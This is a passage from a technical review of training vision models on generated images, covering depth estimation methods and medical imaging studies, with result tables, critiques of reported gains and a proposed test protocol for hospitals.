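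Liu and colleagues emphasise that BRIDGE needs 20 million images, compared with the 62 million used by Depth Anything V2. But BRIDGE had to generate its images, whereas those 62 million were existing photographs. Upadhyay and colleagues needed about three seconds to generate each image with Stable Diffusion 2. At that speed, 20 million images would take nearly 17,000 hours on one graphics card, and Flux is a much larger model.

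### Generating the picture and its depth together

D4D, a method by Papa and colleagues, generates an image and its depth map together. It adds depth as a fourth value alongside each pixel's red, green and blue, and the diffusion model removes noise from all four together, so it learns which depths go with which colours. It takes no prompt. The team trained one generator on NYU Depth v2 and another on KITTI, so both are closed-set.

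They made half of the pairs with settings that favour smooth changes in depth and half with ones that favour detail and abrupt changes. They then trained four small depth models on the 50,000 real NYU images, alone or with synthetic data added. The table gives the RMSE in metres. The generated sets contain 100,000 pairs, and the third column shows the better result from two sizes of rendered set.

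| Depth model | Real only | Real and rendered | Real and generated | Generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseDepth | 0.502 | 0.471 | 0.448 | 0.530 |
| FastDepth | 0.571 | 0.520 | 0.498 | 0.550 |
| SPEED | 0.564 | 0.554 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| METER | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.457 | 0.537 |

Papa and colleagues report that adding generated pairs reduced error by an average of 11.9% on NYU and 6.1% on KITTI. (The reductions calculated from their tables are 11.4% and 5.9%. The reported figures are higher because they divided some differences by the new error instead of the old one.) Error was also 8.2% lower on NYU and 8.1% lower on KITTI than when rendered images were added instead, but the KITTI comparison used 50,000 generated pairs and only 3,000 rendered ones.

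In the last column, two of the four models did slightly better with generated pairs alone than with the real images, while rendered images alone gave errors above one metre. The generated pairs have an advantage because their generator was trained on data from the same rooms and depth camera as the test images. It presumably also learned to reproduce the camera's measurement errors, which the test does not penalise.

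A closed-set generator adds no new facts about rooms, so the gain must come from something else, which may be longer training. All the models trained for 80 epochs, so tripling the training set also tripled the number of steps, and Papa and colleagues report no run with that many steps on real images alone. FastDepth's error fell to 0.492 with 200,000 added pairs but rose to 0.508 with 250,000, the same U shape as in the toy model. On KITTI, the generated pairs lowered METER's RMSE but raised its AbsRel from 0.128 to 0.131.

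### Turning easy photographs into difficult ones

Depth models are fairly accurate on a street in daylight and much worse on the same street at night. Tosi, Zama Ramirez and Poggi (2024), in *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation*, use the good estimates to correct the bad ones:

1. Take a photograph in good conditions and let an existing depth model estimate its depth.
2. Give the depth map to a text-to-image generator with a prompt for night or rain. An add-on called T2I-Adapter makes the generator follow the depth map.
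3. Label the new picture with the depth from the original photograph.
4. Fine-tune the depth model on the easy and difficult pictures together.

The model learns to estimate the same depth at night as it did by day. The label is still wrong wherever the generator adds or moves an object, but the daytime estimate usually has smaller errors than the model would make at night.

The main test used nuScenes, a driving dataset with laser measurements. The generator worked from nuScenes photographs taken on clear days. These are the AbsRel scores before and after fine-tuning:

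| Depth model | Clear day | Night | Rain by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDaS | 0.171 → 0.168 | 0.261 → 0.254 | 0.218 → 0.195 |
| DPT | 0.189 → 0.184 | 0.354 → 0.224 | 0.237 → 0.199 |
| Depth Anything | 0.137 → 0.134 | 0.291 → 0.219 | 0.167 → 0.157 |
| ZoeDepth | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.258 → 0.211 | 0.217 → 0.199 |

DPT's error at night fell by more than a third. ZoeDepth's RMSE on clear days rose slightly, from 8.52 to 8.95 metres, although Tosi and colleagues write that every score improved in all conditions.

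The method also works when the easy photographs come from other datasets. With about 33,000 daytime photographs from five of them, DPT's AbsRel on nuScenes at night fell to 0.263, a drop about 70% as large as the one in the table. An earlier method by Gasperini and colleagues restyles daytime photographs with a GAN that must be trained on real photographs of night and rain. With the same depth network, the two methods were about equal on nuScenes at night, and the GAN method was slightly better on RobotCar, another driving dataset (0.122 against 0.129 at best).

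Glass and mirrors are a harder problem, because instruments that measure depth fail on them too. Tosi and colleagues used no photographs. They generated about 20,000 pictures of ordinary objects, such as wooden bottles and ceramic vessels, estimated their depth, and then had the generator remake the objects in glass or mirror. Training on these images reduced DPT's average error on real transparent and mirrored objects from the Booster dataset from 113 to 80 millimetres. A specialised method that needs real photographs and hand-drawn masks of such objects reached 71 millimetres. The error of the newer Depth Anything fell from 138 to 54 millimetres on these objects, and from 52 to 41 on other materials.

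These pictures needn't obey perspective exactly, because the label only has to match what the model estimated from the easy version. However, the method cannot correct mistakes the model makes in good conditions.

### The rival approach: labelling real photographs

Depth Anything V2 also avoids real depth labels, but it uses no generated images. It starts with rendered images, whose labels are correct even for thin wires and glass vases. Yang and colleagues found that these images look too clean and orderly and cover few kinds of scene. A model trained only on them placed clouds too close and a person's head at a different depth from the body, because the images contained few skies and no people.

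In a first test, Yang and colleagues trained depth models on rendered images using several pretrained networks. Only the largest DINOv2 network gave satisfactory results on photographs. SynCLR, the network that learned from 600 million generated images, was among those that did not. The largest DINOv2 network is too slow for most uses, so they used it as a teacher:

1. Train the teacher on 595,000 rendered images with exact depth.
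2. Let it estimate the depth of 62 million unlabelled photographs.
3. Train smaller models on these photographs only, ignoring the 10% of each picture where the model's prediction differs most from the pseudo-label.

The table shows how much the photographs contributed for a small and a large model:

| Training images | Small: KITTI AbsRel | Small: DA-2K | Large: KITTI AbsRel | Large: DA-2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
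| Rendered | 0.104 | 89.8% | 0.081 | 96.0% |
| Rendered and pseudo-labelled photographs | 0.085 | 94.1% | 0.075 | 97.3% |
| Pseudo-labelled photographs only | 0.078 | 95.3% | 0.074 | 97.1% |

The small model gained most, and it did even better when trained without the rendered images. The photographs supply real appearance and varied scenes, and the rendered images contribute exact geometry through the teacher. Adding photographs with their original labels worked less well because the coarse labels blurred fine detail in the predictions.

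BRIDGE has the same structure, with generated pictures in place of photographs. Liu and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which would be to have one teacher label equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures, then train the same model on each set. This would be the counterpart of the retrieval baseline for classification. For ordinary scenes, photographs are plentiful and have correct perspective without reward-based training. Generated pictures are easier to justify where photographs are rare or where the teacher fails, as with glass at close range or streets at night.

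Litvynchuk and colleagues also chose pseudo-labelled photographs to train EfficientDepth, their fast model for small devices. They trained it on about 2 million labelled and 6 million pseudo-labelled images. The last stage of training used only rendered images, which made the depth maps visibly sharper but lowered the accuracy scores by about 3%.

### Using the generator as the depth model

A generator that draws convincing scenes must have learned something about their geometry, but producing training images may not be the best way to use that knowledge. *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026) turned Qwen-Image-Edit, a generator that edits photographs, into a model that converts a photograph into a greyscale depth map in a single step. Fine-tuning used 74,000 rendered images and no generated ones, and took less than a week on one graphics card.

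Marigold V2 has an AbsRel of 0.054 on KITTI, against 0.074 for Depth Anything V2 in the same comparison. On NYU Depth v2, their scores are 0.036 and 0.045, respectively. The small training set somewhat understates how much data Marigold V2 depends on, since its generator had already learned from an enormous number of images. The model is slow, taking 1.9 seconds to process an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

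Pavlovic and colleagues found that even rendered labels have errors. In HyperSim, a widely used set of rendered rooms, the engine assigns each pixel on the edge of a thin object to the foreground or the background more or less at random. A model trained to match every pixel would have to reproduce this noise. The final stage of training therefore compares the predicted and labeled depths within 5-by-5-pixel blocks, without requiring each value to be in the right place. This reduced errors at object edges by more than a fifth and hardly changed AbsRel.

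The team also applied the same training to two other generators. Before the final stage, the average error (AbsRel) over five test sets was 0.075 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.049 with FLUX.2-klein and 0.041 with Qwen-Image-Edit. As a source of training images for classifiers, however, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had ranked first of thirteen generators, and Qwen-Image, a close relative of Qwen-Image-Edit, had ranked last. Newer generators seem to have learned more about geometry, but they are also much larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which may explain part of their lead in depth estimation.

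## Medical images and the work of expert reviewers

Real medical images are scarce, private and expensive to label, which makes medicine an obvious use for generated ones. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*, a systematic review in the journal *JMIR AI*, Folguera-Profitós (2026) covers 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. These are the median changes compared with training on real images alone:

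| Training images | Measure | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Real and generated | Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Real and generated | AUC | +4.0% |
| Real and generated | Dice | +1.2% |
| Generated only | Dice | −10.2% |

AUC, a standard measure of diagnostic models, is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

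A median is only the middle result. If five studies find changes of −2, 0, 4, 5 and 20 points, the median is 4, although one study found harm and another found no effect. If those two studies stay unpublished, the median rises to 5. The medians don't prove that segmentation benefits less than classification, because the Dice and accuracy figures come largely from different studies with different data. The unit also needs checking, since a "4.3% gain" can mean a rise from 80% to 84.3% or from 80% to 83.4%.

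Folguera-Profitós summarised the results without pooling them, because the studies were too varied and often left out the statistics that pooling requires. Only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design probably did not distort the result. Three quarters used GANs, so the medians are weak evidence about current diffusion models. Fifty studies included judgements by human readers.

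### Patients and hospitals missing from the training data

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, avoided several of these problems. They ran every experiment five times, tested on images from unfamiliar hospitals or countries, and compared X-ray and skin classifiers that had trained for the same number of steps. The method has four steps:

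1. Train a diffusion model on the labelled images and, where available, on unlabelled ones. It receives the diagnosis as an input, and sometimes also the hospital or the patient's sex, age or skin tone.
2. Generate images in which each disease is as common as in the real data but every hospital or group of patients is equally common.
3. Train a classifier that draws each training image at random from the real or the generated set, with a fixed probability for each.
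4. Choose that probability on validation images.

The best share of generated images differed greatly between the three tasks. The last column gives relative changes at an unfamiliar site:

| Task | Best generated share | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples | 50% | Accuracy +48.5% |
| Five conditions in chest X-rays | 100% | Average AUC +5.2% |
| High-risk skin conditions, one sex under-represented | 75% | Sensitivity +63.5% |

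Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly identifies as having it. A relative gain of 63.5% would, for example, raise it from 40% to about 65%.

The 48.5% gain for tissue samples mostly reflects a weak baseline, which used no augmentation. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colours, and ordinary colour augmentation of the real images solves much of that problem. Adding generated images, augmented the same way, raised accuracy by only 3.2% over a model trained on colour-augmented real images.

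The chest X-ray result is more surprising, because a classifier trained only on generated images beat those trained on real ones, even though the generator was not trained on any images from the test hospital. Ktena and colleagues think that generated images show more typical examples of a disease, so the classifier relies less on details peculiar to one hospital. However, the generator was also trained on extra X-rays with uncertain labels, which the classifiers did not use. The AUC rose by 21.1% for an enlarged heart but hardly changed for a partly collapsed lung. The gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

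For the skin images, the training data came from Hawaii and California and included at most 100 images of the less common sex. The 63.5% gain was on Australian images, where the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. These effects were so large partly because the generator had also learned from unlabelled Australian and Colombian images, which the real-only baseline could not use. Another reason is that the sex that was rare in the training set was the more common one in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group counted heavily. When the training set included up to 1,000 images of the rarer sex, adding generated images slightly lowered performance on patients like those in the training data.

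*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that methods which reduced differences between groups at one site did not reliably do so at others, so a hospital can't assume that a fairer model will stay fair elsewhere.

### Replacing ear and bone marrow images step by step

Park, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, varied the share of generated images more finely. Their classifier sorts photographs of the eardrum into healthy, fluid behind the eardrum, and perforated. They added a style input to Stable Diffusion 2.1, so that one prompt could produce varied images, and fine-tuned it on photographs from a hospital in Seoul. They then replaced the classifier's 2,700 real training images in steps of 10%, or kept them all and added generated ones. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten runs except for the real-only baseline:

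| Training images | Same hospital | Outside dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| 20% replaced | 94.1 | 85.3 |
| 50% replaced | 93.1 | 84.1 |
| 90% replaced | 90.1 | 80.9 |
| All replaced | 78.5 | 72.4 |
| All real plus 2,700 generated | 94.8 | 85.8 |
| All real plus 27,000 generated | 93.4 | – |

Replacing the last tenth of the real images with generated ones lowered the score more than replacing the first nine tenths, as in the experiments by Hataya and colleagues on web images. Adding an equal number of generated images to the real ones raised the score by one point at the same hospital and by two on the outside dataset. Adding ten times as many gave a score slightly below the baseline.

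These gains may be inflated or due to chance. Park and colleagues do not report how much the real-only baseline varies between runs. Their other scores typically vary by about half a point at the same hospital and by one point or more on the outside dataset. The generator also trained on 900 validation images that the classifier did not, so the generated images could pass on information from a third more photographs. Adding images from an ordinary fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model gave 94.4 at the same hospital, so the new style input accounts for little of the gain there.

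Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, similarly replaced real training images with GAN images of bone marrow. They had images from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, 236 healthy donors and only 51 patients with a rare subtype. The AUC stayed above 0.95 in all their tests, even with no real training images.

In a separate experiment they kept the real images and added generated ones. Accuracy at telling the rare subtype from healthy marrow rose from 94.17% to 97.09%. This is doubtful evidence that generated images help with rare diseases, because the replacement experiment lists 97.15% for real images alone on the same task, and against that baseline the gain disappears. The generator also seems to have learned from all 51 patients, including those in the classifier's test sets. For telling the rare subtype from other leukaemias,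 the baseline was about 97.7% in both experiments, and accuracy rose to 99.0% with the added images.

### What experts check

Specialists can contribute before any images are generated by describing what each class must look like. For *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang and colleagues who measured exchange rates), a dermatologist wrote a checklist for each of 20 skin conditions, covering the lesion's location, type, shape and size, colour and texture. For lupus, for example, the typical sign is a butterfly-shaped rash across the cheeks. Such descriptions matter because a general-purpose generator may not generate the right image from the name of a disease or cell alone, as with Stable Diffusion 3's blood cells.

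Experts can also notice features that appear in an image without being requested in the prompt. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* describes this for ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. When the prompt asked only for an older patient, Google's Nano Banana might add large deposits or a severe narrowing of the artery. A model trained on such images could learn to treat disease as a sign of age. The prompt therefore has to rule out unwanted features explicitly.

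The reviewers' next task is to reject impossible images. In the same study, an expert examined generated Doppler ultrasound images, which combine a picture of the artery, a colour map of blood flow and a graph of its speed. Each part was recognisable, but the parts sometimes contradicted one another. For example, the picture could show a narrowed artery while the graph did not show the change in flow that the narrowing should cause. A non-specialist, or a filter that scores general appearance, would probably miss such contradictions.

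Some faults are easier to correct. Nano Banana's chest X-rays showed too much of the body and carried a watermark, so the researchers cut off the lowest 30% of each image. They trained classifiers on 220 generated images, with or without this cropping, or on 220 real ones, and tested them on two real datasets:

| Training images | AUC, first dataset | AUC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, as they came | 0.643 | 0.865 |
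| Generated, cropped | 0.792 | 0.877 |
| Real | 0.845 | 0.908 |

Cropping closed about three quarters of the gap on the first dataset and a little over a quarter on the second. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between cropped and real images, but with such small training sets this does not show that the two are equally good.

A reviewer checking labels should first judge each image without knowing its label, because someone who already knows that an image should show melanoma may find signs of it too easily. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* proposes this order for a future study. Reviewers would rate whether the structures are plausible, then name the disease or cell type, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. The researchers would then compare the answers with the intended labels.

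Ktena and colleagues had three dermatologists each review 488 generated skin images, and they found about half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended label 56% of the time. On real images of the same conditions, a dermatologist's first diagnosis agreed with that of colleagues 54% of the time. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the generated label is wrong, and one reviewer's opinion may not be enough to justify changing it.

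Some labels can't be checked by eye. Nano Banana made pairs of carotid ultrasound images, one for a patient with a lower body mass index and one for a patient with a higher one. The images looked plausible, with an average rating of 4 out of 5. But the expert correctly identified which image was which in only 18 of 50 pairs, got 16 wrong and could not decide on the other 16. Adding these images to the training data still slightly improved a model that predicts body mass index, but the researchers don't know whether the model learned real signs of body mass or something else.

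Reviewers need to examine the whole set of generated images to tell whether rare features are missing. Eckardt and colleagues noticed that their generated images of healthy marrow contained no megakaryocytes, the large cells that produce blood platelets. Each image could look normal without one, so rejecting bad images would never have revealed the problem. A reviewer has to list the features that should appear in the set and roughly how often, then count them.

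Researchers can also generate images for groups that are underrepresented in a real dataset. In the carotid study, the real dataset had relatively few people under 45 or over 59. Adding generated images for both groups raised the AUC from 0.748 to 0.777 for the younger group and from 0.790 to 0.814 for the older one. The 95% intervals overlap, so the evidence is encouraging but not firm.

The same checks apply in farming, ecology and industry, but the reviewer needs to be an expert in that subject who can tell the labelled classes apart. A reviewer who only confirms that each picture shows a beetle would miss an edit that turned one species into another. Such edits are probably what went wrong in the species experiments of Li and colleagues.

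### Copies of real patients

Generated images can expose the patients whose images trained the generator. *Using Diffusion Models to Generate Synthetic Labeled Data for Medical Image Segmentation* (Saragih, Hibi and Tyrrell, 2023) describes a generator that repainted polyps, which are growths in the gut, in images from a set of 348. If the mask left the edge of the original polyp visible, the generator reproduced the original image, which it had memorised. The team reduced the problem by making every mask 20 pixels wider.

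Nobody can find such copies from memory, so programs search for them. The usual method measures the cosine similarity between the features of each real image and each generated one, so a reviewer needs to check only the most similar pairs. *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025) describes such a search through 4,963 neck X-rays.

Festag (2026), in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, went further and removed risky images automatically. He fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 2,000 photographs of the eyes of 704 people, who can be identified by their irises. He then used a score called the Cone of Privacy to measure whether a generated eye could be linked to a particular person in the training set. The score detected more than 97% of the privacy threats.

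The images that did not violate privacy were less realistic. Their FID, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, was 82.6, compared with 51.3 for the images that did. FID also tends to be higher for smaller sets, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because a perfect copy of a real eye image is perfectly realistic. A filter that keeps the generated images most similar to real ones may therefore keep the copies.

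These searches vary in thoroughness. Eckardt and colleagues compared the features of all pairs of real and generated images, but made the more detailed pixel comparison for only six generated images per class. Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare conditions and groups as an unsolved problem and decline to call their generated images anonymous. The risk also matters when an outside company's model reviews the images. To protect patients, the *Doctor Approved* team sent only generated images to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this works only if none of those images is a near-copy of a real patient's image.

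### Does expert feedback improve the trained model?

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, measured how a pathologist's judgements affected a classifier. They trained a diffusion model on 128 real images of each of 16 types of bone marrow cell. A pathologist then examined 3,936 generated cells for seven features, such as cell size and nucleus shape, and rejected any with a visible error. Only 1,484 (38%) passed. Among basophils, a rare white blood cell, 14% passed.

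The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and used it to retune the generator. For each generated image, the retuning minimises

loss = −r × log p

where p is the probability that the generator assigns to the image and r is the predicted plausibility. An image with r = 0.9 therefore pulls the generator towards itself nine times as strongly as one with r = 0.1. (The paper codes implausible images as 1, so its formula as printed would reward the bad ones. Presumably the program reverses the coding.) A second term keeps the generator close to the real images.

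They then trained classifiers on 128 images per cell type and tested them on real cells:

| Training images | F1 |
|---|---|
| Generated, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Generated, feedback from a classifier | 63.5 |
| Generated, feedback from the pathologist | 71.8 |
| Generated, pathologist's feedback plus mislabelled real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The fourth row adds real images with deliberately wrong labels to the reward model's training, so that the model also learned to recognise a good image of the wrong cell. Most of the improvement came from the pathologist's judgements, and even a tenth of them had a marked effect. Coverage, a measure of variety, also rose from 57% to 85%.

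However, the pathologist's standard changed over time. In a later review of 400 images from the unmodified generator, the pathologist judged only 21% plausible, compared with 38% the first time. The share rose to 75% for the retuned generator, but a comparison between reviews held at different times could easily have been far off.

*Doctor Approved* tested the use of feedback on generated images in data augmentation, with 3,100 real training images of 20 skin conditions. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with textual inversion and LoRA, then used it to generate two versions of each new image. GPT-4o checked both versions against the five criteria on the dermatologist's checklist, and the one that met more of them was preferred. Further training made the model more likely to repeat the denoising steps that led to the preferred version and less likely to repeat those that led to the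 other. The method used 1,024 pairs, though the benefit levelled off after about 512.

The second column gives the share of images that met at least three of the five criteria when medical experts checked 200 from each source. The others give the accuracy of two classifiers on real photographs:

| Generated images added | Met three or more criteria | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 | 49.9 |
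| Made from prompts | 2.0% | 25.6 | 47.7 |
| Edited from real photographs | 18.5% | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| Edited, after checklist feedback | 55.5% | 38.3 | 55.0 |

Images generated from prompts did harm, even though the generator had been fitted to the dataset. Feedback added 6.9 points to the benefit of editing for the smaller classifier and 4.3 for the larger one. When the checklist had only a one-sentence description of each condition, the total gain for ResNet-18 fell from 9.0 points to 3.5. The corresponding DINOv2 scores are identical to another method's on all four measures, so one set is probably a copying error. Generated images made up a fifth of each training batch. The team apparently chose this share using the test photographs, which may have slightly inflated the gains.

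Both studies used expert knowledge to change the generator, so neither shows the effect of simply discarding images that an expert rejects. Testing that would require training one classifier on expert-approved images and another on an equal number of unreviewed images from the same generator. Sun and colleagues had 1,484 approved images, enough for such a test, but did not report one. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) gives indirect support for filtering when generators train repeatedly on their own output. With 25% real data, an automatic quality filter brought image quality close to that of an unfiltered mix with 50% real data.

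Rejecting images also takes a lot of expert time. At the pathologist's average pass rate, 128 approved cells of one type require about 340 reviews, and 128 basophils require about 940. If one review takes 30 seconds, each approved basophil takes nearly four minutes, which may be longer than labeling a real one. Feedback that retunes the generator benefits every later image, so it is probably a better use of a specialist's time when the team needs thousands of images.

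An expert can also describe what is wrong with a generated image and have the generator fix it. In the Nano Banana study, a reviewer complained that some kidney stones in generated scans looked too round. The researchers turned such comments on ten weak images into editing instructions, and the average plausibility rating rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. That rating measures how the scans look to an expert, and a model may not learn more from the edited scans than from the originals.

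### When realistic images train poorly

Many studies test whether experts can tell generated images from real ones. In these tests, guessing would give about 50%:

| Images | Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of pituitary tumours | 2 neuroradiologists | 49% and 52% |
| X-rays of infants' legs | 3 radiologists | 53% |
| Bone marrow | 8 haematologists | 63% |
| Chest X-rays from Nano Banana | 1 clinician | 76% |

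The first two rows come from *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* and *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*. A score near 50% can have different causes. The neuroradiologists called about four fifths of the scans real, whether they were real or generated. The haematologists tended the other way and mistook 45% of the real images for generated ones. One haematologist was very good at spotting generated images, which he or she recognised by a fabric-like texture in the nuclei of immature cells.

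These scores don't predict how well a model will learn from the images. The clinician recognised most of Nano Banana's chest X-rays as generated, yet a classifier trained on cropped versions came within 0.031 of the AUC achieved with real images on one test set. In a study by Saragih and colleagues, a radiologist rated the quality of ten plain generated polyp images and ten with an extra styling step, and gave all twenty the best grade. The team trained a segmentation model on each kind, with three generated images per real one. Despite the identical grades, Dice was 0.65 with the plain images and 0.80 with the styled ones, compared with 0.87 with real images.

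An expert who reviews images one at a time can't tell whether a thousand of them are nearly the same. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* reports that truncation, a setting that makes a generator's output more typical, raised pathologists' ratings of pancreatic tumour images. It also lowered recall and coverage. Those images were for teaching pathologists, for whom clear and typical examples may be ideal, but training a classifier also requires unusual ones. Networks can also pick up regular errors in fine texture that most people overlook.

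Expert review is most useful for checking medical facts, such as whether a cell has the right nucleus. The only way to find out whether the images help a model is to train it on them.

### A test protocol

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 labelled images for training and wants to know whether to add generated ones. It should first set aside separate patients for validation and testing. None of their images may train the generator or appear in the expert feedback. The hospital can then compare four training sets:

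| Training set | What it is for |
|---|---|
| 800 real images, unaltered | Starting point |
| The same 800 with flips, crops and colour changes | Shows what ordinary augmentation achieves |
| The same, plus 800 generated images | Shows what the generator adds |
| 800 real images with ordinary augmentation, plus the other 200 real ones | Shows what more labelling would add |

The generator should learn only from the 800 images, or the third set will contain information from the other 200. The generated images should be compared with ordinary augmentation. In the tissue study by Ktena and colleagues, the gain was 3.2% over ordinary augmentation and 48.5% over the other baseline. The number of generated images should be chosen using the validation patients.

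All four models need the same number of training steps. With batches of 40, 2,000 steps make 100 epochs of 800 images but only 50 epochs of 1,600, so a model trained on the mixed set uses each real image half as often. Running every model for both 2,000 and 4,000 steps solves this. After 4,000 steps, the model trained on the mixed set has used each real image as often as the model trained on the real set has after 2,000, and the real-set model's results at 4,000 steps show whether longer training alone would have been enough.

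Researchers should train each model at least five times with different random starting points. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, as in the ear study, the difference between single runs of two models has a standard error of 0.7 points. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard error to 0.3, which makes a gain of one point fairly convincing.

More runs can't make up for a small test set, which is often the main problem for rare diseases. With 50 test patients who have the disease, each one accounts for two percentage points of sensitivity. It helps to count the patients on whom two models disagree. Suppose the model trained with generated images is right about 12 patients the other gets wrong, and wrong about 5 the other gets right. Sensitivity has risen by 14 points, but if the models were equally good, chance alone would split the 17 disagreements at least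 this unevenly about one time in seven. The hospital should report these counts for every disease and patient group, because a better average can hide a loss in a small class.

The final test should use real images from another hospital, preferably ones that have never been public. Nano Banana, for example, may have been trained on public medical datasets. A classifier trained on its images to recognise a detached retina reached an AUC of 0.963 on a public dataset but only 0.663 on a private one. A specialised eye model not trained on these images fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so the private set was probably also harder.

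Doctors who act on a model's probabilities also need them to be accurate. Among patients given a 30% risk by the model, about 30% should have the disease. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It stays the same if every predicted risk doubles, for example from 10% to 20% and from 30% to 60%. In the Nano Banana study, models trained only on generated images had AUCs similar to those of the comparison models but tended to overestimate the risk on some tasks.
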